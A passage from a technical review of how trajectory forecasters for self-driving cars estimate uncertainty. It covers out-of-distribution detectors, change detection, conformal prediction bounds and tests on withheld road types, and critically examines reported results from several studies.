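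The experiment can't show that the epistemic part was responsible, because the selection used the merged score. Busy scenes with unpredictable drivers would also score highly, and they may be useful for training simply because so much of the dataset is straight driving. In the high-uncertainty examples that Marvi and colleagues describe, the uncertainty is often about a choice, such as whether a vehicle will yield to a nearby pedestrian, and more data might not reduce it. They report the model's accuracy after retraining, but not whether its uncertainty fell on scenes like those they added, which would be a more direct check.

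Marvi and colleagues also plotted the features of the Argoverse 2 validation scenes and found higher uncertainty where the points were sparse than where they were dense. Posterior Network builds this pattern in through its densities, but here it appeared without them. However, even the scenes in sparse regions come from the same cities as the training data. Feature collapse could also place a scene from a new road in a dense region of the plot, where it would look familiar.

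One remedy for the fixed weights is an ensemble of networks that each output a Normal-Wishart or Dirichlet distribution. The disagreement between their means or probabilities would add the 36 m² that a single posterior omits. However, this would require training and running several networks, which these methods were designed to avoid.

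## Detectors and error bounds that leave the weights fixed

A planner can decide to slow down, leave a wider gap or ask a human driver to take over if it has a warning that a forecast may be wrong or a bound on the forecast's likely error. It does not need the posterior over the forecaster's weights, so several research groups leave the trained network unchanged and add a separate component that supplies the warning or the bound.

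Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, point out that most forecasters give no measure of reliability, so a planner has to treat every forecast as equally reliable. Running five networks would provide this measure but add 400% to the running time, whereas their two extra modules add about 5% and don't require retraining the forecaster. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, note that many existing uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated and come with no guarantee.

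| Method | Information used on the road | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density | The scene's features | A score for how unusual the scene is |
| Error regression | The scene's features | A predicted error |
| Change detection | Errors of earlier forecasts | An alarm |
| Conformal prediction | Errors on scenes set aside beforehand | A region with a stated chance of containing the vehicle |

### Feature density and predicted error

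Wiederer and colleagues start from HiVT, whose encoder describes each road user with 128 features. After training the forecaster they freeze it and fit a mixture of six Gaussians to the features of the training scenes. The score of a new scene with features h is

score = −log Σ꜀ φ꜀ N(h; μ꜀, Σ꜀)

where φ꜀, μ꜀ and Σ꜀ are the weight, mean and covariance of Gaussian c. Suppose there is only one feature, straight streets cluster around 0 and bends around 4, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and half the weight. A typical street or bend then scores 1.6, and a scene at 10 scores 19.6. A roundabout that the encoder places at 4 also scores 1.6, so feature collapse defeats this detector just as it defeats Posterior Network.

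The second module is a small network that receives the same features and learns to predict the forecaster's error, measured as the average displacement of the candidate paths, weighted by their probabilities. At a T-junction where drivers split evenly, half the probability always falls on the wrong branch, so the predicted error should be high even if the logs contain thousands of such junctions. The module therefore combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is acceptable if the planner only needs an estimate of how reliable the path is.

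Wiederer and colleagues tested both modules on the Shifts dataset. The training set has 388,406 recordings from Moscow in dry weather, and the test set has 36,804 recordings, of which 9,939 involve rain, snow or other cities such as Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. They judged each score by its AUROC for separating shifted scenes from familiar ones and by its rejection area (lower is better), the kind of measure Marvi and colleagues used.

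| Score, all on the same forecaster | AUROC for shifted scenes | Rejection area |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Predicted error | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Gaussian process output layer (SNGP) | 0.526 | 0.265 |
| Spread of the forecast's own Gaussians | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Order of the true errors | – | 0.190 |

Feature density was the best detector, but its AUROC of 0.568 is only slightly better than guessing. Wiederer and colleagues also chose the number of Gaussians using validation data that included labelled shifted scenes, which a developer preparing for unforeseen roads wouldn't have. Some of the weakness comes from the labels, which record weather and place, while the forecaster receives only tracks and a map. A car driving straight down an ordinary street in the snow may therefore closely resemble the training data and need no warning. Still,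 the average error was 20% higher on the shifted scenes (1.23 metres against 1.03), so there was a loss of accuracy to detect.

Predicted error was much better at finding bad forecasts, and its ranking was close to the best possible. The forecast's own spread was almost as good, as expected, since maximum likelihood training already fits it to the errors. Both could fail on a new road, but there was little sign of this on Shifts. The area for predicted error, divided by the average error, was 0.215 on familiar scenes and 0.220 on shifted ones, so it ranked forecasts about equally well on both. However, a change of city or weather is a milder test than a type of junction missing from the logs.

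### Both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass

In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model*, Suk and Kim (2025) estimate epistemic uncertainty from feature density and aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the forecast. Their network forecasts a vehicle's speed in steps of 1 metre per second and its change of heading in steps of 5 degrees, up to two seconds ahead. They use spectral normalisation to limit feature collapse. After training, they pass 800,000 validation samples through the network and fit one Gaussian to the features of each speed class and each heading class. Speed and heading have separate densities, so a planner can tell whether the epistemic uncertainty is about the vehicle's speed or its heading.

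The model was trained in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a town with crossroads and a roundabout. The unfamiliar scenes came from a highway map with up to six lanes.

| | Single pass | Ensemble of eight | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, speed | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.492 |
| AUROC, heading | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.546 |
| Time for ten vehicles (s) | 0.034 | 0.111 | 0.735 |

An ensemble of four networks reached only 0.760 for speed and 0.933 for heading. Suk and Kim recommend at least 20 forecasts per second, and only the single-pass method was that fast on their hardware.

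The near-perfect detection is weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads than it seems, because the highway map also has higher speed limits and the forecaster receives each vehicle's speed. A simple rule that flagged any vehicle faster than town traffic might have scored well too. Feature density did far worse on Shifts, a harder test because the differences are subtler.

Suk and Kim propose widening a vehicle's predicted path in proportion to its epistemic uncertainty score when that score is high. They call this a last resort because nobody can work out the best response to an unreliable forecast once the model is in use. They switched the widening off in their driving experiments. In a simulated roundabout where a neighbouring car cut across to an exit, their method gave the self-driving car 1.91 seconds to react, compared with 1.49 seconds for a single-path forecaster. That gain came from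 the aleatoric part of the method, which added alternative paths.

### Watching the errors as they happen

Feature density can be computed as soon as a scene appears, but it reveals unfamiliar scenes only if the encoder keeps them distinct from familiar ones. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) instead compare each forecast with what the vehicle then did. They try to detect when the errors stop resembling those on familiar roads, so that the car can hand control to a human driver.

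Their method adapts CUSUM, a procedure from industrial quality control. Let f be the probability density of errors on familiar roads and g the density on unfamiliar ones. After each new error εₜ, the software updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log [g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)])

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose errors are roughly Gaussian, with a mean of 1 metre on familiar roads and 3 metres on unfamiliar ones, and a standard deviation of 1 metre on both. Each error ε then adds 2(ε − 2) to the total. In the following sequence, the car enters an unfamiliar road at the fifth forecast, and b is 6.

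| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

The isolated error of 2.4 metres has no lasting effect, but three large errors in a row trigger the alarm. A threshold of 2 would have triggered it two forecasts earlier, but would also produce more false alarms. If the car checks each vehicle ten times a second, one false alarm per 36,000 checks means one an hour per vehicle, or about twenty an hour when it monitors twenty vehicles.

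Because change detection uses the vehicle's actual path, it can reveal an error that every member of an ensemble shares. But the warning comes late, because the full error of a five-second forecast is known only after five seconds. By then, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second has covered 50 metres and may have left the roundabout. Scoring only the first second of each path would shorten the wait, but errors are small that early.

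Guo and colleagues report detecting unfamiliar scenes 95% faster than classical sequential methods do, with few false alarms. They created these scenes by shifting one past position in a vehicle's track while keeping the motion plausible. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to altered histories, although they motivate the method with traffic circles that are underrepresented in training data.

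CUSUM needs the density g, which nobody knows for a road the car has never driven on. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces g with the familiar density shifted up by κ, the smallest increase in error that the designer wants to detect. In the example above, κ is 2 metres.

Detectors can also raise false alarms on familiar roads. If errors average 3 metres at any busy junction, the alarm will sound there however many such junctions the logs contain. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore models ordinary driving as a process that switches between a low-error and a high-error state, and raises an alarm only when errors fit neither. This roughly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because situations that are familiar but unpredictable fit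 the high-error state. However, the method would also miss an unfamiliar road whose errors resemble those of a busy junction.

### Conformal prediction

An alarm doesn't tell the planner how much room to leave. Conformal prediction gives it a region around the forecast that contains the vehicle's true position with a chosen probability. In its simplest form the procedure is:

1. Set aside calibration scenes that played no part in training.
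2. Run the trained forecaster on them and measure the error in each, for example the distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a target probability of 1 − δ, take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the radius r.
5. On the road, draw a circle of radius r around each predicted position.

With 999 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9, so the radius is the 900th smallest error. The guarantee is

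P(error in a new scene ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ

The 90% guarantee holds for any forecaster, since an inaccurate one gets a large radius. It requires only that the 999 calibration scenes and the new scene are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scenes is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

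A new road layout breaks that assumption. In the earlier example, the forecaster's errors along one coordinate have a standard deviation of 1 metre on logged roads and 4 metres at a roundabout. Calibration on the logged roads gives a 90% radius of about 1.64 metres, but only 32% of errors at the roundabout fall within that radius. The radius and its 90% label stay the same, so the planner receives no sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

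The guarantee is an average over all scenes, so it can be misleading even when it holds. If roundabouts make up 1% of both the calibration scenes and the scenes on the road, the circles contain the true position 90% of the time overall, but still only about 32% of the time at roundabouts.

### Separate bounds for each kind of scene

Shu and colleagues address the averaging problem by calibrating separately for each kind of scene. They use GameFormer, a forecaster that models how road users react to one another, and nuPlan, a dataset with over 1,300 hours of driving. They measure errors along the route separately from errors to the side of it, because a vehicle that brakes early and one that drifts out of its lane pose different problems for a planner.

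Shu and colleagues also require the region to contain the whole eight-second path. Separate regions for five moments, each with a 95% guarantee, guarantee only a 75% chance that all five hold together. Treating the moments as unrelated would make the regions wider than necessary, since a forecast that is badly wrong at four seconds is usually wrong at five. Shu and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to learn the distribution of errors at each moment, and another to learn how errors at different moments are related.

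A further step estimates how much of each path a planner can use. It converts the region's width into a risk between 0 and 1 and cuts the path off where the risk reaches 0.8.

| Kind of scene | Coverage, 90% target | Average area of region (m²), 90% target | Usable part of the 8 s path (s), 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 3.9 |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 | 0.8 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 | 1.1 |
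| "Roundabout" | 92.8% | 118 | 2.5 |

Coverage was close to or above the target in every class. But the regions for intersections were very large, at 691 square metres, the area of a square with 26-metre sides. A planner that avoided all of it might never enter the junction. With a 95% target, the usable part of the path shrank to half a second or less in every class. Much of this reflects the forecaster's limits. In one intersection scene that Shu and colleagues describe, all the candidate paths showed a lane change to the right, but the vehicle turned left.

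Shu and colleagues built the "roundabout" class from nuPlan scenes tagged as pick-up and drop-off areas, so that row provides no evidence about roundabouts.

Calibrating by class restores the guarantee within each class, provided that the car recognises the class correctly and that the scenes it meets resemble the calibration scenes for that class. A 95% target also requires at least 19 calibration scenes per class, because the rank in step 4 can't exceed the number of errors. A class with fewer scenes gets an infinite radius. For a road layout with no class of its own, the car has to use another class's radius, and the guarantee again doesn't cover that layout.

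### Bounds that adapt on the road

Adaptive methods update the bound as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple version in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which raises or lowers the working miss rate αₜ after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Ten misses in a row raise the working target from 90% to 99%.

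This recovers the correct average over a long drive without assuming exchangeability. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most about 91/T in this example. For a ten-second drive through a roundabout, at ten forecasts a second, the limit is 0.91, which guarantees practically nothing. The method can also correct the average by producing uselessly large regions. In the earlier example, a 99% radius from familiar roads is 2.6 metres, which covers only 48% of errors at the roundabout. Further misses push α so low that the region becomes the whole map, which counts as a success.

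Adding new errors to the calibration set would let the radius grow. Shu and colleagues propose using roadside sensors to record where vehicles actually went, so that the system can keep recalibrating, but they have not tested this. Recalibrating this way would help later cars at the roundabout more than the first one.

### Conformal bounds with epistemic estimates inside

Conformal prediction doesn't have to replace a posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* uses it to correct the scale of uncertainty estimates from a deep ensemble or from dropout. Instead of ranking plain distances, it divides each error by the predicted spread:

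score = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e)

Here e is the gap between the predicted and true positions, and Σ is the total covariance, aleatoric plus epistemic. For each moment of the forecast, with 685 calibration scenes and a 95% target, the multiplier q is the 652nd smallest score. The region is the ellipse given by Σ, scaled by q in every direction.

The region can now grow when the networks disagree. In one dimension, suppose q is 2 and the aleatoric standard deviation is 1 metre. On a familiar road where the networks agree, the region extends 2 metres either side of the forecast. At a roundabout where their forecasts differ with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 metres, and the region extends 6.3 metres either side. If the true errors there have a standard deviation of 4 metres, this region contains 89% of them, while a region fixed at 2 metres would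 contain 38%. No theorem guarantees the 89%. If the networks all agree on the wrong path, the region stays at 2 metres.

On the highway data, calibration brought the coverage of both versions close to the 95% target.

| | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before calibration | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Coverage after calibration | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Average width of region after calibration (m) | 2.61 | 2.11 |

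The ensemble achieved the same coverage with regions 19% narrower, which leaves a planner more room. How much calibration helped is less certain, because the first row of the table conflicts with the paper's description of uncalibrated coverage as above the stated confidence at most levels and close to it near 95%.

Calibration multiplies every covariance at a given moment by the same number, so it can't change which forecasts at that moment look least certain. Exchangeability is plausible here because the calibration and test scenes came from the same recordings. However, the experiment did not test whether disagreement between the networks would widen the regions enough on a new kind of road.

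## Tests on roads held out of the training data

Researchers can test a forecaster on unfamiliar scenes by training it on some of the places, road types or speeds in a dataset and testing it on the rest. The sensors and labelling stay the same, so fewer things change than when a forecaster moves to another dataset. Such a test can measure how far accuracy falls, whether the probabilities still match outcomes, and whether uncertainty is higher on the withheld scenes. Most of the studies below report only some of these results.

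### How overconfident CoverNet became

Itkina and Kochenderfer ran two such tests on nuScenes using CoverNet, a point-estimate network, with 64 anchors. For the map test, they trained it on 8,110 cases from Holland Village and Queenstown, two neighbourhoods of Singapore, and tested it on 364 cases from Boston scenes with a roundabout in their description. For the speed test, they trained it on 25,669 cases in which the vehicle had moved less than 10 metres in the past second (under 36 km/h), and tested it on 3,267 faster ones.

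| CoverNet | Map test, familiar | Map test, withheld | Speed test, familiar | Speed test, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the most likely path (m) | 4.73 | 6.11 | 4.33 | 7.13 |
| Calibration error | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.339 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.873 | 0.985 | 0.837 | 1.011 |
| AUROC of confidence, correct against incorrect forecasts | 0.594 | 0.415 | 0.638 | 0.430 |

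On fast traffic, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. This calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but the Brier score shows that it was too high. A forecast that gives all 64 anchors the same probability scores 0.992 by the paper's formula. CoverNet scored 1.011 on fast traffic, slightly worse than an equal split, which can happen only if a network often concentrates probability on the wrong anchors. On the Boston roads it scored 0.985, barely better than an equal split. The last row of the table is below 0.5 for both withheld sets, which means that CoverNet tended to be more confident in its wrong forecasts than in its right ones.

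Error in metres is a less reliable measure of the network's performance in the speed test. If a forecast gets a vehicle's speed wrong by 10%, it will be 3 metres out after six seconds at 5 metres per second, and 6 metres out at 10. Some of the 65% rise in error would therefore occur even if the network's percentage error were the same for fast and slow traffic.

CoverNet's confidence did not reliably distinguish new scenes from familiar ones. When Itkina and Kochenderfer used CoverNet's top probability to separate familiar from withheld scenes, the AUROC was 0.690 in the map test and 0.241 in the speed test. An AUROC of 0.241 means that in about 76% of pairs of one slow and one fast vehicle, CoverNet was more confident about the fast one, although it had not trained on fast vehicles. A network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs can thus be lower or higher than on familiar ones, as one would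 expect if training does not constrain it on unfamiliar inputs.

The rise on fast traffic may come from how the network extrapolates. CoverNet receives the vehicle's speed as a separate number alongside the image, so a fast vehicle's speed lies above the training range, and ReLU logits can keep growing as that number increases. The network may also have learned from slow traffic that moving cars are easier to forecast than stationary ones, and extended that pattern to faster cars. The experiment did not test either explanation.

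### Detecting the withheld scenes

Itkina and Kochenderfer compared a single CoverNet with ensembles of five and ten CoverNets, and with ISAP, their evidential network. They measured familiarity by total evidence for ISAP, and by the variance of the predicted anchor's probability across the networks for the ensembles. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from withheld scenes.

| Score | Map test | Speed test |
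|---|---|---|
| CoverNet, top probability | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Ensemble of 5, top probability | 0.786 | 0.218 |
| Ensemble of 10, top probability | 0.777 | 0.240 |
| Ensemble of 5, variance | 0.552 | 0.693 |
| Ensemble of 10, variance | 0.553 | 0.913 |
| ISAP, top probability | 0.806 | 0.871 |
| ISAP, total evidence | 0.838 | 0.955 |

ISAP's evidence was the best detector in both tests. In the map test, its lead was 0.29 over the ensembles' variance but only 0.05 over the top probability of the smaller ensemble's averaged forecast.

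The variance may have done badly because it depends on the size of the probabilities as well as on how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks give the predicted anchor probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on a familiar street, for a variance of 0.01. At a roundabout, both spread their probabilities widely and give the predicted anchor 0.10 and 0.02. These differ by a factor of five, but their variance is only 0.0016, so the roundabout scores as the more familiar scene. Mutual information compares the networks' full forecasts and might have done better, but the paper gives no detection score for it.

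One of the ensemble results looks like an artefact. For fast traffic, the paper reports that the variance of the ten-network ensemble separated correct from incorrect forecasts with an AUROC of 0.991. Average precision, which is high when correct forecasts fill the top of the ranking, was 0.034 for the same task. Both numbers would result if only one of the 3,267 forecasts counted as correct and it ranked about 30th. But the ensemble's other results imply that hundreds were correct, so the 0.991 is not good evidence for or against ensembles.

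Averaging over networks improved the probabilities much more on the Boston roads than on fast traffic. On the Boston roads, the calibration error was 0.200 for CoverNet, 0.087 for the ensemble of ten and 0.102 for ISAP. On fast traffic, the ensemble reduced the error only from 0.339 to 0.280, while ISAP reduced it to 0.053. This fits the difference between underspecified and structural failures. The networks seem to have made different mistakes on the Boston roads, which partly cancelled out. On fast traffic, they seem to have been overconfident in the same way, since the averaged top probability was as misleading as CoverNet's own.

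In the map test, the ensemble of ten and ISAP were less well calibrated than CoverNet on familiar roads. Their calibration errors were 0.092 and 0.113, compared with 0.056 for CoverNet. The ensembles had the most accurate top path on these roads, with an average error of 4.23 metres, compared with 4.73 for CoverNet and 4.82 for ISAP. Itkina and Kochenderfer did not report path errors for the ensembles or ISAP on the withheld scenes.

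Although ISAP needs only a single pass, it was slower than the ensemble of five, making 0.80 forecasts per second on the test hardware compared with 0.92 for the ensemble and 4.6 for CoverNet. It has to evaluate 192 density networks, one for each anchor in each of its three subjects (motion, map and traffic). A version with one set of features and 64 density networks made 1.8 forecasts per second and scored 0.756 in the map test. Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest that dividing the uncertainty among simpler subjects made it easier to estimate. However, ISAP also had a smaller image encoder than the other models and extra training to reconstruct its inputs, so the division may not explain the whole difference in scores.

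### Other explanations for the scores

The map test changed driving side, city and layout together, so a detector could score well without recognising roundabouts. Oncoming traffic passes on a driver's right in Singapore and on the left in Boston, and a detector that responded only to this difference could flag any two-way street in Boston. But some of the withheld Boston scenes show straight roads, so a detector that responded only to roundabouts would lose points for treating those as familiar. The score could therefore overstate or understate how well ISAP recognises roundabouts.

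Two controls would help separate the causes. Researchers could run the same trained model on Boston scenes without roundabouts, or train it on those scenes and withhold only Boston's roundabouts. Itkina and Kochenderfer report neither. They do show one Boston roundabout where the map evidence was much lower than on a straight Singapore street. The model should flag a roundabout like this, but the comparison covers only one pair of scenes.

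The 364 withheld cases are also less varied than 364 independent cases would be. Schlauch and colleagues count about 50,000 forecasting cases in nuScenes, and these come from at most 1,000 scenes, or about 50 per scene. At that rate, the 364 cases would come from seven or eight scenes. Many would show the same roundabout, and some would show the same vehicle half a second later. Itkina and Kochenderfer also don't report how much their results vary across repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.05 between two methods could be partly due to chance.

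The speed test has far more cases and a clearer boundary, but it is too easy in one respect. Cases were withheld if the vehicle had moved more than 10 metres in the past second, and every model receives the vehicle's past motion. A rule that checked this distance would have an AUROC of 1, compared with ISAP's 0.955. The result is still informative because ISAP was not given the quantity that would change. Its motion evidence fell as speed rose, roughly in line with the number of training examples, while its traffic evidence stayed fairly flat. In one withheld scene with a fast car in dense traffic, the traffic evidence remained high because dense traffic was common in the slow training data.

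### Entropy at unseen locations

The INTERACTION dataset, recorded at 18 locations around the world, allows a larger test. Of its 22,498 test cases, 7,898 come from locations absent from the training data. Lu and colleagues used these 7,898 cases to compare SeNeVA, their latent-variable mixture model, with an ensemble built on VectorNet, a forecaster that takes lists of coordinates as input. The shift between training and test data is smaller than in the map test on nuScenes, because the training data include merging lanes, roundabouts and intersections from other places.

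The SeNeVA paper reports that the model's entropy was 1.5% higher at unseen merging lanes, 0.6% higher at unseen roundabouts and 0.5% lower at unseen intersections. Percentages are a poor way to judge these shifts, because the entropy of a continuous position depends on the unit of length. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would add the same amount to every entropy, which would change the percentages but not the differences.

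The shifts are better compared with the spread of the entropies, which the paper gives in brackets without saying what measure of spread it uses. If the bracketed figures are standard deviations across cases and the entropies are roughly Gaussian, one can calculate the AUROC that each shift implies.

| Road type | SeNeVA, familiar → unseen | Implied AUROC | Ensemble, familiar → unseen | Implied AUROC |
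|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes | 422.6 (2.6) → 429.3 (4.3) | 0.91 | 91.0 (5.3) → 87.7 (9.0) | 0.38 |
| Roundabouts | 428.1 (4.6) → 431.2 (4.5) | 0.68 | 95.6 (7.6) → 104.6 (8.4) | 0.79 |
| Intersections | 429.6 (5.6) → 427.1 (4.3) | 0.36 | 92.7 (6.8) → 76.4 (5.4) | 0.03 |

On this reading, a shift of 1.5% at merging lanes is large, while at roundabouts the two groups overlap heavily. SeNeVA separated unfamiliar data better than the ensemble at merging lanes, but the ensemble did better at roundabouts. At intersections, both methods had lower entropy on the unseen locations, and the ensemble's was lower by more than twice its spread. These results only partly support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that SeNeVA distinguishes unfamiliar data better than the ensemble. SeNeVA's clearer advantage was that it ran much faster.

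Lu and colleagues suggest that the result at intersections may reflect the more complex traffic there, which includes cyclists and pedestrians. This could be right if the familiar intersections happen to be busier than the new ones. Because both methods measure total entropy, a quiet new intersection can have a lower value than a busy familiar one even if epistemic uncertainty is higher at the new one. The comparison therefore can't show whether epistemic uncertainty rose or fell on any of the three road types.

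One solution is to keep the test scenes fixed and change the training data. A researcher could train one model with the logs from a particular junction and another without them. The aleatoric uncertainty at that junction would be the same for both, so any consistent difference in the models' uncertainty would come from the missing data, as long as the two training sets were of similar size.

### Accuracy when a road type is missing

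GNeVA's tests come close to that design, but they measure accuracy. The model puts a distribution over the mean and precision of each possible end position. Lu and colleagues trained it on only the intersections in INTERACTION, then on only the roundabouts, and then on the full dataset. The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres for six forecast paths.

| Training scenes | Tested on intersections | Tested on roundabouts |
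|---|---|---|
| Intersections only | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.61 / 1.56 |
| Roundabouts only | 0.56 / 1.39 | 0.44 / 1.08 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model trained on intersections performs similarly on roundabouts, where its minADE was 0.61 metres, about 9% higher than the 0.56 metres on intersections. But that comparison mixes the effect of missing training data with any difference in how hard the two road types are to forecast. A model trained on roundabouts had a minADE of 0.44 metres on the same roundabouts, so training on intersections instead raised the error by 39%.

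On intersections, however, the model trained on roundabouts was as accurate as the one trained on intersections, possibly because drivers at a roundabout also yield, turn and follow straight approach roads, so roundabout logs cover much of what happens at an intersection. The two groups may also have had different amounts of training data. Compared with training on the matching road type alone, training on the full dataset lowered minADE by 45% on intersections and by 27% on roundabouts, though the full dataset contains more scenes as well as more variety.

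These tests don't show whether GNeVA's posterior helped. The paper reports no entropy, likelihood or calibration error for them, and no results for a point-estimate network trained on the same restricted data. GNeVA could have lost accuracy at roundabouts while its forecast either widened appropriately or stayed narrow.

One illustrated case suggests that GNeVA's predicted distribution can stay too narrow at unseen locations. The road had a small roundabout, while those common in the training data were large. The distribution followed the curve of the road but covered only the path to the nearest exit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness on rare road shapes. A planner relying on the forecast would have had no warning that the car might continue past that exit.

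### Training in one city and forecasting in another

Schlauch and colleagues tested whether their SNGP, a CoverNet with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer, predicts better in a city it was not trained on. They trained each model separately on the Boston and Singapore parts of nuScenes and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the correct anchor among the 415 candidates (lower is better).

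| Model | Boston, trained there | Boston, trained in Singapore | Singapore, trained there | Singapore, trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 3.57 | 3.93 | 3.69 | 3.88 |
| CoverNet pretrained on the on-road rule | 3.41 | 4.09 | 3.49 | 3.70 |
| SNGP | 3.32 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 3.58 |
| SNGP with the on-road prior | 3.26 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.52 |

The SNGP gave better probabilities than CoverNet in every column. The difference of 0.28 in Boston after training in Singapore means that the SNGP gave the correct anchor about 1.3 times as much probability, on a geometric average. But training in the other city instead of locally hurt both models about equally. In Singapore, CoverNet did worse by 0.19 and the SNGP by 0.20. In Boston, they did worse by 0.36 and 0.33. These results therefore give little evidence that the SNGP was more robust to a change of city.

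The two directions differ partly because Boston has 19,629 training cases and Singapore only 12,557. Models trained in Singapore and tested in Boston were therefore at a disadvantage from having less data as well as from the change of city. The tests in Singapore are clearer evidence that location matters, because models trained in Boston did worse there than models trained in Singapore, despite having 56% more training cases.

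The prior that vehicles usually stay on the road helped only a little, although that rule should hold in any city. For an SNGP trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the prior lowered the negative log-likelihood from 3.58 to 3.52 and raised the share of forecasts that stayed on the road from 83% to 85%. For one trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, it made no difference to the likelihood, and the average rank of the correct anchor was slightly worse, at 21.6 compared with 20.8.

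A forecaster can also follow the rule too closely. Schlauch and colleagues pretrained an ordinary CoverNet on the rule, then trained it further in Singapore without a penalty to preserve what it had learned. In Boston, 96% of its forecasts stayed on the road, compared with 90% for plain CoverNet. But its most likely path was less accurate, with an average error of 6.65 metres against 5.83, and its likelihood was the worst of the four models. Many anchors stay on the road, and the rule can't be used to predict which of them a driver will take.

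On Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, the SNGP's advantage in unfamiliar cities disappeared with more training data. After training on 9,968 cases from Palo Alto, its negative log-likelihood in the other five cities was 3.37, compared with 3.63 for the pretrained CoverNet, which used a single set of weights and had learned the on-road rule. After training on 42,214 cases from Miami, the figures were 3.11 and 3.10.

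Schlauch and colleagues did not report whether the variance from the SNGP's output layer was higher in the new city. The tests show that the model forecasts well, but they do not show that a planner could use the model's uncertainty to recognise a place where the car had never driven.

### From a detection score to a safer car

A detection score such as ISAP's 0.838 would be hard to act on in a car. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow Gaussians of equal width, and one scene in a hundred is unfamiliar. Catching 80% of the unfamiliar scenes would then mean false alarms in 29% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 scenes, that gives 80 correct alarms and about 2,900 false ones. Limiting false alarms to 1% of familiar scenes would mean missing 82% of the unfamiliar ones. With ISAP's score from the speed test, 0.955, catching 80% would still produce about 600 false alarms.

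Correctly flagging a road as unfamiliar may not always be useful. Li and colleagues argue that estimating epistemic uncertainty is closely tied to how well a forecaster adapts to new roads. If it can't adapt to an unfamiliar lane layout, it will treat ordinary driving there as rare behaviour. A forecaster that does adapt should have low epistemic uncertainty on many withheld roads, because it has learned what it needs from other roads. After training on roundabouts alone, for example, GNeVA forecast intersections as accurately as a model trained on them, so a warning at every intersection would have slowed the car without avoiding extra errors. Those warnings would still raise a detection AUROC, which counts every withheld scene as one to flag.

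Li and colleagues therefore designed their forecaster, UQnet, both to generalise and to measure uncertainty. It is an ensemble in which each network divides the road ahead into a grid and predicts the probability that the vehicle will end up in each cell. The mutual information between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty, and an extra component discourages the networks from relying on spurious correlations. They report that UQnet's forecasts were more robust in generalisation tests on INTERACTION than those of models without that component. They also found that knowledge of how driving changes with speed was essential for transferring a model from slow to fast traffic, which agrees with CoverNet's poor results on fast vehicles.

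The choice of entropy over variance matters for tests on new layouts. At a fork, the two branches lie close together, while at a T-junction they point in opposite directions. If a driver is equally likely to take either branch, the entropy over the two branches is the same in both places, but the variance of the future position is much larger at the T-junction. A variance score could therefore differ between two sets of roads because their branches meet at different angles, even if the forecaster's epistemic uncertainty were the same on both.

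Uncertainty is more useful to a planner if it identifies the wrong forecasts among the withheld scenes, and Itkina and Kochenderfer report how well it does this. ISAP's evidence for its chosen anchor separated correct from incorrect forecasts with an AUROC of 0.707 on the Boston roads and 0.745 on fast traffic. CoverNet's top probability scored 0.415 and 0.430, so ISAP would have been a much better basis for deciding which forecasts to trust. A forecast counted as correct only if the model chose the closest of 64 anchors, so a near miss and a path into the wrong exit were treated as equal errors.

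None of these experiments included a planner, so they did not test how a car would respond to a warning, even a reliable one. The choice of response matters because braking hard at the entrance to a roundabout could cause a collision with the car behind, while leaving a wider gap might avoid one.

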